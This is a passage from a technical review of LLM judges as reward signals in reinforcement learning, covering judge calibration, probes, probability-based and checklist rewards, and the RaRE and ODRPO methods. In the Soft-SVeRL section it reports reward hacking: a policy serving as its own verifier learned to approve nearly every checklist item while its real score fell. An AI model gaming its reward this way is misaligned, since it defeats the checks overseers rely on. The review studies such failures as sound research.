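| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. This average weights all five bins equally, whereas ECE weights them by size. Most token probabilities were in the two outer bins, so their ECE would probably be a little higher than 0.27.

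The stated probabilities were also more informative. A's win rate ranged from 12% in the lowest bin to 76% in the highest, compared with 31% to 61% for token probabilities, and rescaling can't close that gap. In the middle of the range, A won less often as its token probability rose, though those bins probably contain few pairs.

A judge's stated uncertainty can also be inaccurate. When Landesberg asked a judge for 95% confidence intervals around its ratings, only 74% of the intervals contained the reference score. The interval widths were still useful for finding the prompts where a better judge would help most.

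### When higher confidence goes with more errors

Overconfidence does fairly little harm if the judge is still more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, asked three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, whether a source text supported a claim or summary. On two public benchmarks, the AUROC of the answer token's probability ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, so the models had a slight to considerable tendency to be more confident when they were wrong.

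GPT-4.1-mini had a similar problem on the SummEval benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.37. When it answered in JSON, over 99% of its verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999. Using probabilities like these as rewards is risky under standard GRPO, which scales up even the gap between 0.9991 and 0.9999 into full-sized advantages. If wrong answers in a group get higher probabilities than right ones, the update reinforces the wrong answers.

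These AUROCs can't establish whether that would happen, because they pool "yes" and "no" verdicts. A judge that is most confident in its "no" verdicts and makes most of its errors there would have a low AUROC even if its "yes" probabilities ranked answers correctly. The problem also isn't universal. On seven yes-or-no checks from the company's own evaluation system, GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities had AUROCs from 0.60 to nearly 1.

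*VERDI* estimates confidence from the judge's written reasoning. It measures seven features, including how many reasoning steps agree with the final verdict and how many quotations occur in the source. A logistic regression with Platt scaling, fitted to labelled examples, combines them. This raised the AUROC to 0.56–0.70 for the Qwen3.5 models and 0.72 for GPT-4.1-mini on SummEval.

The comparison favours *VERDI*, because Qi and colleagues fitted it to labels but left the token probabilities as they were. A curve fitted to the token probabilities could have had a negative slope, which would reverse their ranking. On SummEval, this would raise the 27-billion-parameter model's AUROC from 0.325 to 0.675, above *VERDI*'s 0.637. But it would be unwise to rely on a reversed score, because the same model's AUROC on the other benchmark, FEVER, was 0.48, which reversing would raise only to 0.52.

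### Probes on hidden states

*Calibrating LLM Judges* uses *linear probes*, which are linear functions of the judge's activations at the last token, usually from a middle layer, to predict whether the verdict is right. Training minimizes the Brier score on labelled pairs from PPE. The judge writes about its uncertainty before giving a verdict, so the activations can also reflect what it wrote.

On held-out PPE pairs with objectively correct answers, the probes had an ECE of 0.02 to 0.08 across six judges, compared with 0.07 to 0.21 for stated confidence. The probes needed one call per verdict, while the voting methods needed ten. The table shows results for three of the judges on benchmarks that were not used to train the probes. Each cell lists stated confidence first and the probe second.

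| Judge | ECE, JudgeBench | AUROC, JudgeBench | ECE, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.145 → 0.077 | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.045 → 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 → 0.059 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.027 → 0.106 |
| J1 8B | 0.263 → 0.135 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.007 → 0.190 |

The probes roughly halved the ECE on JudgeBench but barely improved the AUROC, so they corrected the general level of confidence without getting much better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. On RewardBench, where the judges are more accurate, the probes were too cautious and did worse than the judges' stated confidence. The paper presents this caution as an advantage where false confidence is harmful. But the probes may have partly learned how often the judge was right on their training data and applied that rate to easier questions, which would also fit the low AUROCs. A policy that improves during training could cause the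 same mismatch.

### Probabilities when people disagree

All of these tests assume that one answer is correct. But when people compare two essays or two pieces of advice, 60 in 100 may prefer B and 40 may prefer A without either group being mistaken. A calibrated judge should then report 0.6 for B, the share of people who prefer it. Asking more people would give a more precise estimate of that share but wouldn't move it towards 1.

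Comparing a judge's confidence with the majority label gives the wrong result when annotators disagree. If 60% of annotators choose B, the label is always "B", and a judge that correctly reports 0.6 looks underconfident by 40 points. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that this makes calibration to the majority theoretically unsound. They propose comparing the model with the annotators for each item on how often people choose each option, how the options rank, and how evenly opinion is split.

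The item-by-item comparison is needed even if the labels are individual votes. Suppose people split 90 to 10 on half of the pairs and 50 to 50 on the rest. A judge that outputs 0.7 every time has an ECE of zero against the votes, but its output differs from the vote share by 0.2 on every pair.

When the reward is the share of people who prefer an answer to a reference, it doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it. An answer that 60% of people slightly prefer gets the same 0.6 as one that 60% love and 40% hate. Using shares doesn't protect minority tastes either, because a policy that maximizes the expected share still moves towards whatever most people prefer. It does move less strongly in that direction on prompts where people disagree, provided that the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

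Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state this share. For pairs with several annotations, they fine-tuned the judge to write the observed share. For pairs with only one vote y (1 for B, 0 for A), they used reinforcement learning and rewarded the stated probability p with 1 − (p − y)². This is the earlier Brier reward with 1 added, so stating the true share earns the most on average. If 80% of annotators prefer B, stating 0.8 earns 0.84 on average and stating 1 earns 0.80.

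With 50,000 annotations in total, collecting one vote on each of 50,000 prompts worked better than collecting ten votes on each of 5,000. The table compares the resulting judges with token probabilities from the untrained models, before and after temperature scaling.

| Judge and method | Squared error against the share | Agreement with the majority | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, token probabilities | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 |
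| Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 |
| Gemma-2-9B, reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, token probabilities | 0.178 | 73.8% | 0.210 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, temperature scaling | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 |

For Gemma, rescaling with a single fitted number achieved about four fifths of full training's reduction in squared error and a slightly lower ECE. Training more clearly improved the judges' choices, which rescaling can't do. It also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. Qwen gave the same verdict after a swap 90% of the time, up from 65% with token probabilities.

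The ECE column may suffer from the problem that Baan and colleagues describe. If the calibration measures used all the individual votes, the Brier score would exceed the squared error by the same amount for every method. The published differences range from 0.018 to 0.039 across the three Gemma rows, which suggests that the labels were majority choices. If so, the squared error is the better guide. GRPO may also have limited how well calibrated the trained judges became, because dividing by the standard deviation favours overstated probabilities, as explained earlier. Li and colleagues say they used GRPO and do not mention changing this step.

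The larger limitation is that the "annotators" were Gemini-2.5-Flash voting under randomly chosen personas. On a separate test set, the trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three human experts 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But this only tests the judge's choices, so it's still unclear whether its probabilities match the shares of real people who would vote each way.

### Learning a distribution over quality levels

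The *Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model*, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, introduced, builds uncertainty into the rating of each single answer. It reads the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "9" and treats them as a distribution over quality. From ordinary preference pairs, training maximizes the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred answer beats one drawn for the rejected answer:

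P(preferred wins) = Σ p(preferred gets s) · p(rejected gets less than s)

If the preferred answer is equally likely to score 5 or 7, and the rejected answer scores 4 with probability 0.4 and 6 with probability 0.6, the probability that the preferred answer scores higher is 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.7.

Chen and colleagues note that such distributions can represent disagreement, for example with one peak for people who like an answer and another for people who don't. The loss allows this in principle. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, the model can reproduce the vote exactly by putting all of B's probability on 5 and splitting A's between 9 (0.7) and 1 (0.3). But preference datasets usually record a single winner for each pair. The loss is then lowest when the two distributions don't overlap, and the paper's analysis shows that training pushes preferred answers towards 9 and rejected ones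 towards 1. A narrow distribution may therefore reflect the training objective more than agreement among people.

To tie the ratings to absolute quality, the developers added labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" and trained the model to put its probability on 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. They then measured calibration over these three tiers on RewardBench:

| Model (32 billion parameters) | Accuracy | ECE |
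|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, untrained | 69.6% | 0.267 |
| Trained on preferences | 81.0% | 0.106 |
| Trained on preferences and quality labels | 90.9% | 0.052 |

If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence equals their accuracy plus their ECE, which gives 96%, 92% and 96%. On that assumption, the fully trained model is as confident as the untrained one, and its ECE is lower because it is right more often.

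The model also ranked answers better than a Bradley-Terry model of the same size, by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points on four benchmarks, when its expected rating was used as the score. Using the most likely rating instead lowered its results by 8.7 to 17.5 points, which the paper attributes to ties.

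## Training runs that compare coarse, fine and probability-based rewards

The most direct test of granularity is to train the same policy twice, changing only the form of the judge's verdict, and compare the resulting policies. Few published experiments do this. Most also change the scale, the judge or the number of questions the judge answers, so how strongly each result supports a conclusion about granularity depends on what the researchers held fixed.

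### True or false against 0 to 10

Zhang and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. In one setup, their judge marks each rubric criterion true or false, and in the other it rates the answer on each criterion from 0 to 10. They used GRPO with a group size of eight to train two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each policy trained separately on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the policies on two test sets per subject, which gives 16 comparisons of the two setups.

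Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and lowered the share of uniform groups in seven. They produced the higher mean test score in 10 of the 16 comparisons (7 of 8 with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but only 3 of 8 with Qwen2.5-3B). The table gives means and standard deviations over repeated runs for the Qwen3-1.7B policy.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-3B judge, true/false | Qwen2.5-3B judge, 0–10 | GPT-OSS-20B judge, true/false | GPT-OSS-20B judge, 0–10 |
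|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.260 ± 0.005 | 0.252 ± 0.008 | 0.261 ± 0.004 | 0.269 ± 0.003 |
| RaR-Medicine | 0.313 ± 0.008 | 0.315 ± 0.004 | 0.321 ± 0.004 | 0.326 ± 0.005 |
| ResearchQA | 0.558 ± 0.006 | 0.555 ± 0.013 | 0.557 ± 0.007 | 0.589 ± 0.014 |
| RaR-Science | 0.516 ± 0.005 | 0.505 ± 0.002 | 0.522 ± 0.007 | 0.520 ± 0.011 |

Most of these gaps are small. The difference exceeds the sum of the two standard deviations in only five of the 16 comparisons, four favouring ratings and one favouring true/false. The average gain from ratings was 0.011 with GPT-OSS-20B and 0.004 with Qwen2.5-3B. Each trained policy appears on two test sets, so the comparisons are not independent, and 10 wins out of 16 is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. In another test, with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge, ratings did better in three of four comparisons. That test used each run's best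 validation score, which can favour a run just because its scores fluctuate more.

The gains may have been modest partly because the true/false rewards were already fine-grained. Each rubric had several weighted criteria, so only 26–38% of answer pairs tied and only 3–8% of groups were uniform. If a judge instead gave each answer a single pass-or-fail verdict and 90% of answers passed, 43% of groups of eight would be uniform, by the formula given earlier. Finer verdicts might therefore help such a judge more than they helped in this experiment, where the reward already gave partial credit.

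Ratings did not make the judge consistently more accurate. Accuracy with ratings was lower in all four settings for GPT-OSS-20B, the judge that benefited most from ratings in training, but higher in three for Qwen2.5-3B. However, Zhang and colleagues did not score the two formats on equal terms. They compared true/false verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models, and ratings with the average of those models' ratings. A rating of 7 where the reference is 8 counts as 90% correct, while a wrong true/false verdict counts as zero. Ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings, but that measure gave them the same partial credit.

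### Critique before or after the verdict

The same study, using only true/false verdicts, tested whether the judge should write its critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Putting the verdict first gave the best mean score in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict to match it, which can't happen if the verdict comes first.

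The averages below, over the two policies and four test sets, fit that explanation. They also include the 0–10 ratings from the first experiment.

| Verdict format | Qwen2.5-3B judge | GPT-OSS-20B judge |
|---|---|---|
| True/false after a critique | 0.341 | 0.352 |
| True/false, no critique | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| True/false before a critique | 0.359 | 0.353 |
| 0–10 rating | 0.344 | 0.363 |

Moving the verdict to the front raised the score in all eight comparisons with the weaker judge, by an average of 0.018, but made practically no difference with the stronger judge.

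The first experiment may have changed the order of the judge's output as well as the scale, because the published true/false prompt puts the explanation first, while the published rating prompt lists the score first. The ratings win 7 of 16 comparisons, instead of 10, when the true/false verdicts also come before the explanation. They still win 7 of 8 with GPT-OSS-20B, but lose all eight with Qwen2.5-3B.

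So the finer scale keeps its advantage only with the stronger judge. When Girrbach and colleagues audited fixed answers, a longer scale also helped a large Llama judge more than a small one.

The experiments on critique order are also evidence against crediting the gains to fewer ties. With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, putting the verdict first raised the tie rate in all four settings, in one case from 38.0% to 45.5%, but the policies still improved. When GPT-OSS-20B judged a Qwen3-1.7B policy trained on medical questions, dropping the critique raised the tie rate from 34.8% to 69.4% and the share of uniform groups from 6.2% to 38.8%. The test scores barely changed, from 0.261 to 0.262 on HealthBench and from 0.321 to 0.323 on RaR-Medicine. The tie figures come from the first 80 steps of a single run, so they may not be typical of the repeated runs behind the scores. But if ties were the main obstacle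 to learning, an increase this large should have visibly affected the scores.

Ties were more common and policies were worse when the judge checked all the criteria in one call instead of separately. With Qwen2.5-3B judging Qwen3-1.7B's science answers, the tie rate rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the RaR-Science score fell from 0.516 to 0.494. The single call also made the verdicts less accurate in seven of the study's eight settings, so the worse policies could be due to ties, errors or both.

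### Token probabilities in place of verdicts

Token probabilities have been used to compute rewards since at least *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which abbreviates reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback. In its "direct" method, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the expected rating, computed from the model's token probabilities. The main comparison was with a separate reward model trained on AI preferences. It tested whether developers could do without that reward model, not whether the expected rating was a better reward than the emitted one.

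*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares binary and soft rewards more directly. A verifier decides whether the last line of the policy's solution matches an expert's reference answer. The binary reward is this verdict, 1 or 0, and the soft reward is the probability of a positive verdict, read from the judgement token. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on either 30,000 school mathematics problems or 30,000 college-level exam questions from many subjects. Su and colleagues ran each of three training algorithms with two verifiers, Qwen2.5-72B and a 7B model they had trained on its verdicts. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

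| Algorithm | Verifier | Maths, binary | Maths, soft | Multi-subject, binary | Multi-subject, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72B | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE | 7B | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO | 72B | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| RLOO | 7B | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

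On mathematics, binary and soft rewards scored within a point of each other in all six comparisons, with binary ahead in five. Su and colleagues think the verifier gave most mathematical answers probabilities close to 0 or 1, which would make soft rewards nearly the same as binary ones. On the multi-subject questions, soft rewards scored about four points higher than binary rewards with REINFORCE and about two points higher with RLOO. With REINFORCE++, they scored 1.5 points lower with one verifier and made no difference with the other.

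The multi-subject test has 6,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the larger gains are more than luck in the choice of test questions. But each cell of the table contains a single score, so the table doesn't show how much results would vary across repeated training runs. With binary rewards from the 72B verifier, switching from REINFORCE to REINFORCE++ raised accuracy from 26.6% to 30.3%. Keeping REINFORCE and switching to soft rewards also gave 30.3%. Soft rewards may have compensated for noise that REINFORCE++ handles by other means.

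Su and colleagues attribute the gains to more cautious scoring of ambiguous answers. But in their formula the verifier samples its binary verdict, so an ambiguous answer would earn about the same average reward under binary and probability-based scoring. The average update should also be about the same, because their algorithms divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch, which depends little on any one answer. Lower noise is therefore the more likely explanation, unless the verifier used greedy decoding in practice.

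In the same experiment, a fine-grained reward did much worse than a binary one. Su and colleagues replaced the verifier with simple rules. The binary rule checks whether the reference answer appears in the policy's answer. The soft rule computes the Jaccard similarity between the two texts, which is the share of their combined vocabulary that appears in both. This similarity can take far more values, but it penalizes a correct answer for every extra word. With RLOO, accuracy on mathematics was 58.5% under the binary rule and 44.6% under the soft rule. On the multi-subject questions, accuracy was 26.3% under the binary rule and 16.6% under the soft rule, which is close to the untrained policy's 15.0%.

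### Partial credit from a checklist

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives "soft" another meaning. It divides each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, has a verifier judge each one, and uses the share satisfied as the reward. This is in effect a rubric with equal weights.

The study trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check. The alternative reward was the same verifier's single yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer.

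| Reward | IFEval, GPT-OSS-20B verifier | IFEval, GPT-OSS-120B verifier |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per answer | 80.80% | 85.58% |
| Share of checklist items satisfied | 84.20% | 85.00% |

The untrained policy scored 73.89%, and a policy trained with the checking program itself reached 88.92%. The checklist helped with the weaker verifier but made no clear difference with the stronger one. A gap of 0.6 points is well within sampling error on a test of this size.

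Dash and colleagues derive conditions under which a checklist should help. They measure two rates for each kind of verdict: how often the verifier passes something that meets the requirements, and how often it rejects something that doesn't. For GPT-OSS-20B, the first rate was 0.477 for whole answers and 0.873 for single requirements. The second was 0.662 and 0.717. If an answer meets a share s of its requirements, its expected checklist reward is

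(1 − 0.717) + (0.873 + 0.717 − 1) · s = 0.283 + 0.590 · s

A perfect answer receives an average reward of 0.873, an answer that meets two of three requirements receives 0.676, and an answer that meets one receives 0.480. With one verdict per answer, the perfect answer receives 0.477 and the other two each receive 0.338.

The checklist thus separates the perfect answer from the near miss by 0.20 instead of 0.14, and it also distinguishes the two imperfect answers. It is also less noisy if the errors on different items are independent. The average of K verdicts then has a variance of at most 1/(4K), so the standard deviation with three items is at most 0.29, compared with 0.50 for a single verdict with a 0.477 chance of passing.

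The drawback is that the near miss earns a substantial reward despite failing the instruction. The paper's theorem compares each reward's update with the update that perfect pass-or-fail verdicts would produce. It guarantees that the checklist's update is closer only if partial credit is small enough. With these rates and three requirements, the guarantee covers the answer that meets one requirement but not the answer that meets two. The checklist doesn't necessarily do worse on the near miss, because GRPO removes any reward that all answers in a group share, while the theorem counts that shared reward as an error.

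This experiment holds the policy, training prompts and verifier model fixed, but it does not isolate granularity, because the checklist also changes the verifier's task. A third model, DeepSeek-R1, lists the requirements, so the verifier no longer has to find them. The quality of that list mattered more than the choice between a checklist and a single verdict. After 200 training steps with the 20B verifier, rewarding the share of satisfied checklist items gave 82.41% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, 75.07% with checklists written by the untrained policy, and 85.90% with checklists made from the true requirements.

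Partial credit also failed to prevent reward hacking when the policy acted as its own verifier. The model learned to answer "yes" to nearly every checklist item, which raised its reward while its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. Dash and colleagues countered this by training the model on labelled verdicts and penalizing "yes" votes on answers that had failed the checklist. The best version, in which the model voted eight times on each item, reached 77.02%, compared with 76.27% for three votes. The extra votes changed how strict the reward was as well as how noisy it was. An item passes if at least 75% of the votes are "yes", which requires all three votes out of three but only six out of eight. An item that gets a "yes" 80% of the time therefore passes 51% of the time with three votes and 80% of the time with eight.

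Kwok and colleagues also used their 20-level expected rating, whose offline tests were described earlier, as a training reward. With Qwen3-8B and GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, they report about 1.1 times the sample efficiency, or the same performance with roughly 9% fewer samples. In a simulated robotics benchmark with another algorithm, the gain over a sparse reward was about 1.8 times, and the final success rate was also higher. A robot's task has many steps, so a score that tracks progress can help much more there than on a mathematics answer that is either right or wrong. A gain over a sparse reward doesn't isolate the effect of granularity, because the verifier's score adds a second model's judgment of the attempt as well as a finer scale.

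### Weighting judges by their certainty

A judge's token probabilities give both its expected rating and its uncertainty. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used both in RaRE, a method that combines two judges. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical questions. Each judge received the whole rubric and returned one overall rating.

They first trained with single judges and ordinary whole-number ratings. Depending on which of five judges supplied the reward, the trained policy scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained one. They then combined GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, the two best judges in that test. For each judge they computed the expected rating E on a 1–5 scale and the variance of its rating distribution, and set

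weight = 1 / (1 + variance)

reward = (1/5) · Σ (weight · E) / Σ weight

Suppose one judge assigns all its probability to a rating of 4, and the other splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. The second judge has an expected rating of 3 and a variance of 4, so its weight is 0.2 and the first judge's is 1. The combined rating is (4 + 0.6)/1.2 = 3.83, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

RaRE's second component masks answers on which the judges disagree. If the judges' ratings of an answer differ by more than 30% of the scale's range (1.2 points on a 1–5 scale), the algorithm replaces that answer's reward with the average reward of the group's unmasked answers. The answer then has an advantage of zero and does not contribute to the update.

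| Reward | HealthBench score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 | 0.328–0.349 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.329–0.349 |
| Both, expected ratings weighted by certainty | 0.330 | 0.320–0.339 |
| Both, weighted by certainty, with the mask | 0.364 | 0.353–0.374 |

Expected ratings weighted by certainty did slightly worse than either judge on its own, though the intervals overlap. The gain came only with the mask. The mask also helped without probabilities, raising the score from 0.307 to 0.347 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite with averaged whole-number ratings.

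One of the paper's examples suggests why certainty may be a poor weight. The question was whether a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother may be overridden, and the rubric required the answer to say that it should not be. The policy's answer was that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave this answer an expected rating of 4.99 out of 5, which is possible only if it put almost all its probability on 5. A newer DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. The formula gives GPT-4o-mini nearly the maximum weight here, so weighting by certainty can't correct the mistake, whereas the mask removes the answer from the update.

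In four further training runs with these two judges, the mask removed about a quarter of the answers. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of these disagreements, so the mask was filtering out answers that a lenient judge rated higher than a strict one did, rather than random errors by both judges.

Liu and colleagues also attribute much of the final result to the expected ratings. With the mask in place, training with the same two judges scored 0.295 using whole-number ratings and 0.364 using expected ratings. This evidence for probability-based rewards is weakened by a difference in scale, which the paper's list of settings gives as 1–10 for whole-number ratings and 1–5 for expected ratings. Changing the scale changes the judge's instructions and which answers the mask removes, because two whole-number ratings on a 1–10 scale have to differ by at least three points to exceed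 the threshold. The 0.295 is also well below the score from training with either judge alone using whole-number ratings, and neither coarse scores nor the mask obviously explains the drop.

Other results in the paper suggest that scores vary widely between training runs. On the half of the test prompts that Liu and colleagues used for tuning, RaRE scored 0.331 without a mask, 0.235 with a threshold of 25%, 0.365 with 30% and 0.337 with 35%. It is hard to see why the score should fall by 13 points when the threshold changes from 30% to 25%, which removes slightly more answers, and by three points when it changes to 35%, which removes slightly fewer.

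Weighting each judge by the probability of its most likely rating, instead of by inverse variance, lowered the score on a 1,000-prompt subset from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained policy's score. This was surprising because the two formulas usually give similar rewards. For example, if one judge assigns probability 0.9 to a rating of 4 and 0.1 to a 5, and the other assigns 0.7 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 4, the combined rating is 3.72 under one formula and 3.75 under the other. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't account for differences between training runs.

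GPT-4o-mini had been both a training judge and the grader of the final policies, so Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade the same answers. RaRE still scored higher than the best single-judge policy, 0.355 to 0.332. The researchers also repeated the experiment on science questions, with five training runs per method. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the certainty-weighted ratings reached 0.372 without the mask and 0.412 with it. The best single judge reached 0.406, and the difference from RaRE is not statistically significant.

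### Probes as reward judges

A probe also produces a continuous score, but it learns that score from labels. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of frozen Qwen3 models to predict whether GPT-4o would consider a rubric criterion satisfied. The reward was the weighted average of the probe's probabilities. The baseline was Qwen3-8B, which wrote a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion.

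All runs trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same science questions with the same GRPO settings, and GPT-4o graded the results. The middle column of the table shows how well each judge agreed with GPT-4o's labels on a fixed set of answers, measured by macro-F1, which weights satisfied and unsatisfied criteria equally.

| Reward judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 0.232 |
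| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe trained the best policy and needed 2.3 hours of judging time, while the 8B judge needed 25.0 hours, 10.7 times as much. Using the probe shortened the whole run by less, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because generating answers and updating the policy also take time and some of the judging ran in parallel. In a blind comparison, human readers preferred the probe-trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's on 72 of 100 questions. They did not compare the probe-trained policy with the one trained on written verdicts.

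This is good evidence that a small probe can judge effectively with little compute, but it doesn't isolate the effect of score granularity, because the two judges also differ in model size and supervision. Unlike the 8B judge, the probe was trained on 3,766 of GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o was also the final grader, so the probe could have learned the grader's standards.

The table also compares two judges of the same size, and the continuous reward gave the worse result. The policy trained with the 8B probe scored 0.506, against 0.594 for the policy trained with written verdicts from the same model, even though the probe had the labels and agreed much better with GPT-4o on fixed answers.

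Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many scores near the extremes, which left little variation within a group. Standard GRPO would enlarge the remaining gaps, but it would also enlarge the probe's errors. Having too few training labels may have contributed to the extreme scores. The researchers fitted the 1.7B reward probe to about 3,400 labels and kept the rest for choosing its settings. The 8B model has 4,096 activations per layer, so if its probe used the same labels, it had more adjustable weights than examples. A classifier with more weights than examples can fit its training labels almost perfectly and become overconfident on new answers. The agreement figures in the table can't be used to check for this problem, because they come from probes fitted to nearly five times as many labels.

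Using the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the reward would have tested granularity more directly, since they require neither labels nor a different model. Xie and colleagues tested these probabilities only on fixed answers. For the 8B model, they agreed with GPT-4o better than written verdicts did (0.756 against 0.609). For the 1.7B model, the two were almost equal (0.449 and 0.443).

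## Training runs that average, rank or decompose discrete verdicts

Using token probabilities or probes requires access to the judge's internals, which some providers hide. A developer who receives only a discrete verdict, such as a 7 or an "A", can still change how the training algorithm uses it.

### Splitting a rating into thresholds

Patel and colleagues designed ODRPO for judges whose ratings vary from call to call. It replaces each rating from 1 to K with a series of yes-or-no questions: is the rating at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to K? Each question gets its own GRPO advantages, and the method adds them up:

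Aᵢ = Σₖ (1[rᵢ ≥ k] − μₖ) / σₖ

Here 1[rᵢ ≥ k] is 1 if answer i reaches level k and 0 otherwise, μₖ is the share of the group that reaches level k, and σₖ = √(μₖ(1 − μₖ)). A level that all or none of the answers reach adds nothing.

Suppose a judge rates four answers 8 and four answers 7. Only the threshold at 8 divides the group, so GRPO and ODRPO both give the 8s an advantage of +1 and the 7s an advantage of −1. Now suppose the judge misrates one of the 7s as a 2. The table shows each set of advantages rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 so that the methods can be compared.

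| Method | Rated 8 | Rated 7 | Misrated as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.59 | +0.07 | −2.57 |
| ODRPO, equal weights | +0.53 | +0.16 | −2.61 |
| ODRPO, Gini weights | +0.70 | −0.11 | −2.45 |
| ODRPO, Gini-median weights | +0.84 | −0.39 | −2.18 |

GRPO now slightly reinforces the answers rated 7, because the outlier has pulled the mean below 7. It also shrinks the gap in advantage between the 8s and the 7s from 2 to 0.53. ODRPO's raw sums keep that gap at exactly 2, which is what Patel and colleagues mean when they say that the method confines a judge's error to a few levels. But the misrated answer is the only failure at five thresholds, each of which lowers its raw advantage by 2.65, bringing the total to −14.2. When the advantages are put back on a common scale, equal-weight ODRPO handles the outlier a little worse than GRPO does.

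The weights do the protecting. Gini weighting multiplies each level's advantages by

√k · (0.1 + 4μₖ(1 − μₖ))

which is largest where the group splits evenly and small where one answer stands alone. The Gini-median version also shrinks the weight of levels below the group's median rating (7.5 in the example).

Patel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback prompts. Qwen3-30B rated each answer once from 1 to 10. The baselines were GRPO and MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. The table gives the average of three benchmarks: faithfulness to a supplied document, win rate against the untrained policy, and IFEval.

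| Policy and normalization | Baseline | ODRPO, Gini | ODRPO, Gini-median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 0.469 | 0.475 | 0.481 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 0.445 | 0.458 | 0.460 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 0.442 | 0.448 | 0.449 |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 0.438 | 0.448 | 0.452 |

ODRPO has the higher average in all eight comparisons, and it adds no measurable training time. The paper's headline improvements of 14.8% and 7.5% are relative gains over MaxRL on single benchmarks. ODRPO's averages are only 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than GRPO's. On the win-rate benchmark, ODRPO's lead over GRPO was 0.2 to 1.3 points, which is smaller than the standard error of roughly 1.7 points that each win rate has with 805 prompts.

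Equal weights scored 0.478 in the first setting, better than Gini weights, and had the highest win rate of any version. If the gains came from protection against outliers, equal weights should have done worst. Another possible explanation for the gains is a sudden drop in training reward about 60% of the way through the plain GRPO run for Qwen2.5-7B, which did not occur in the ODRPO runs. This difference may mean that ODRPO is more stable, or the GRPO run may have been unlucky.

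### Does GRPO have an objective?

Patel and colleagues also prove that GRPO doesn't in general follow the gradient of any single objective when ratings have three or more levels. The reason can be seen in a group of two answers, where the better-rated answer gets +1 and the worse gets −1 whether they are one level apart or two.

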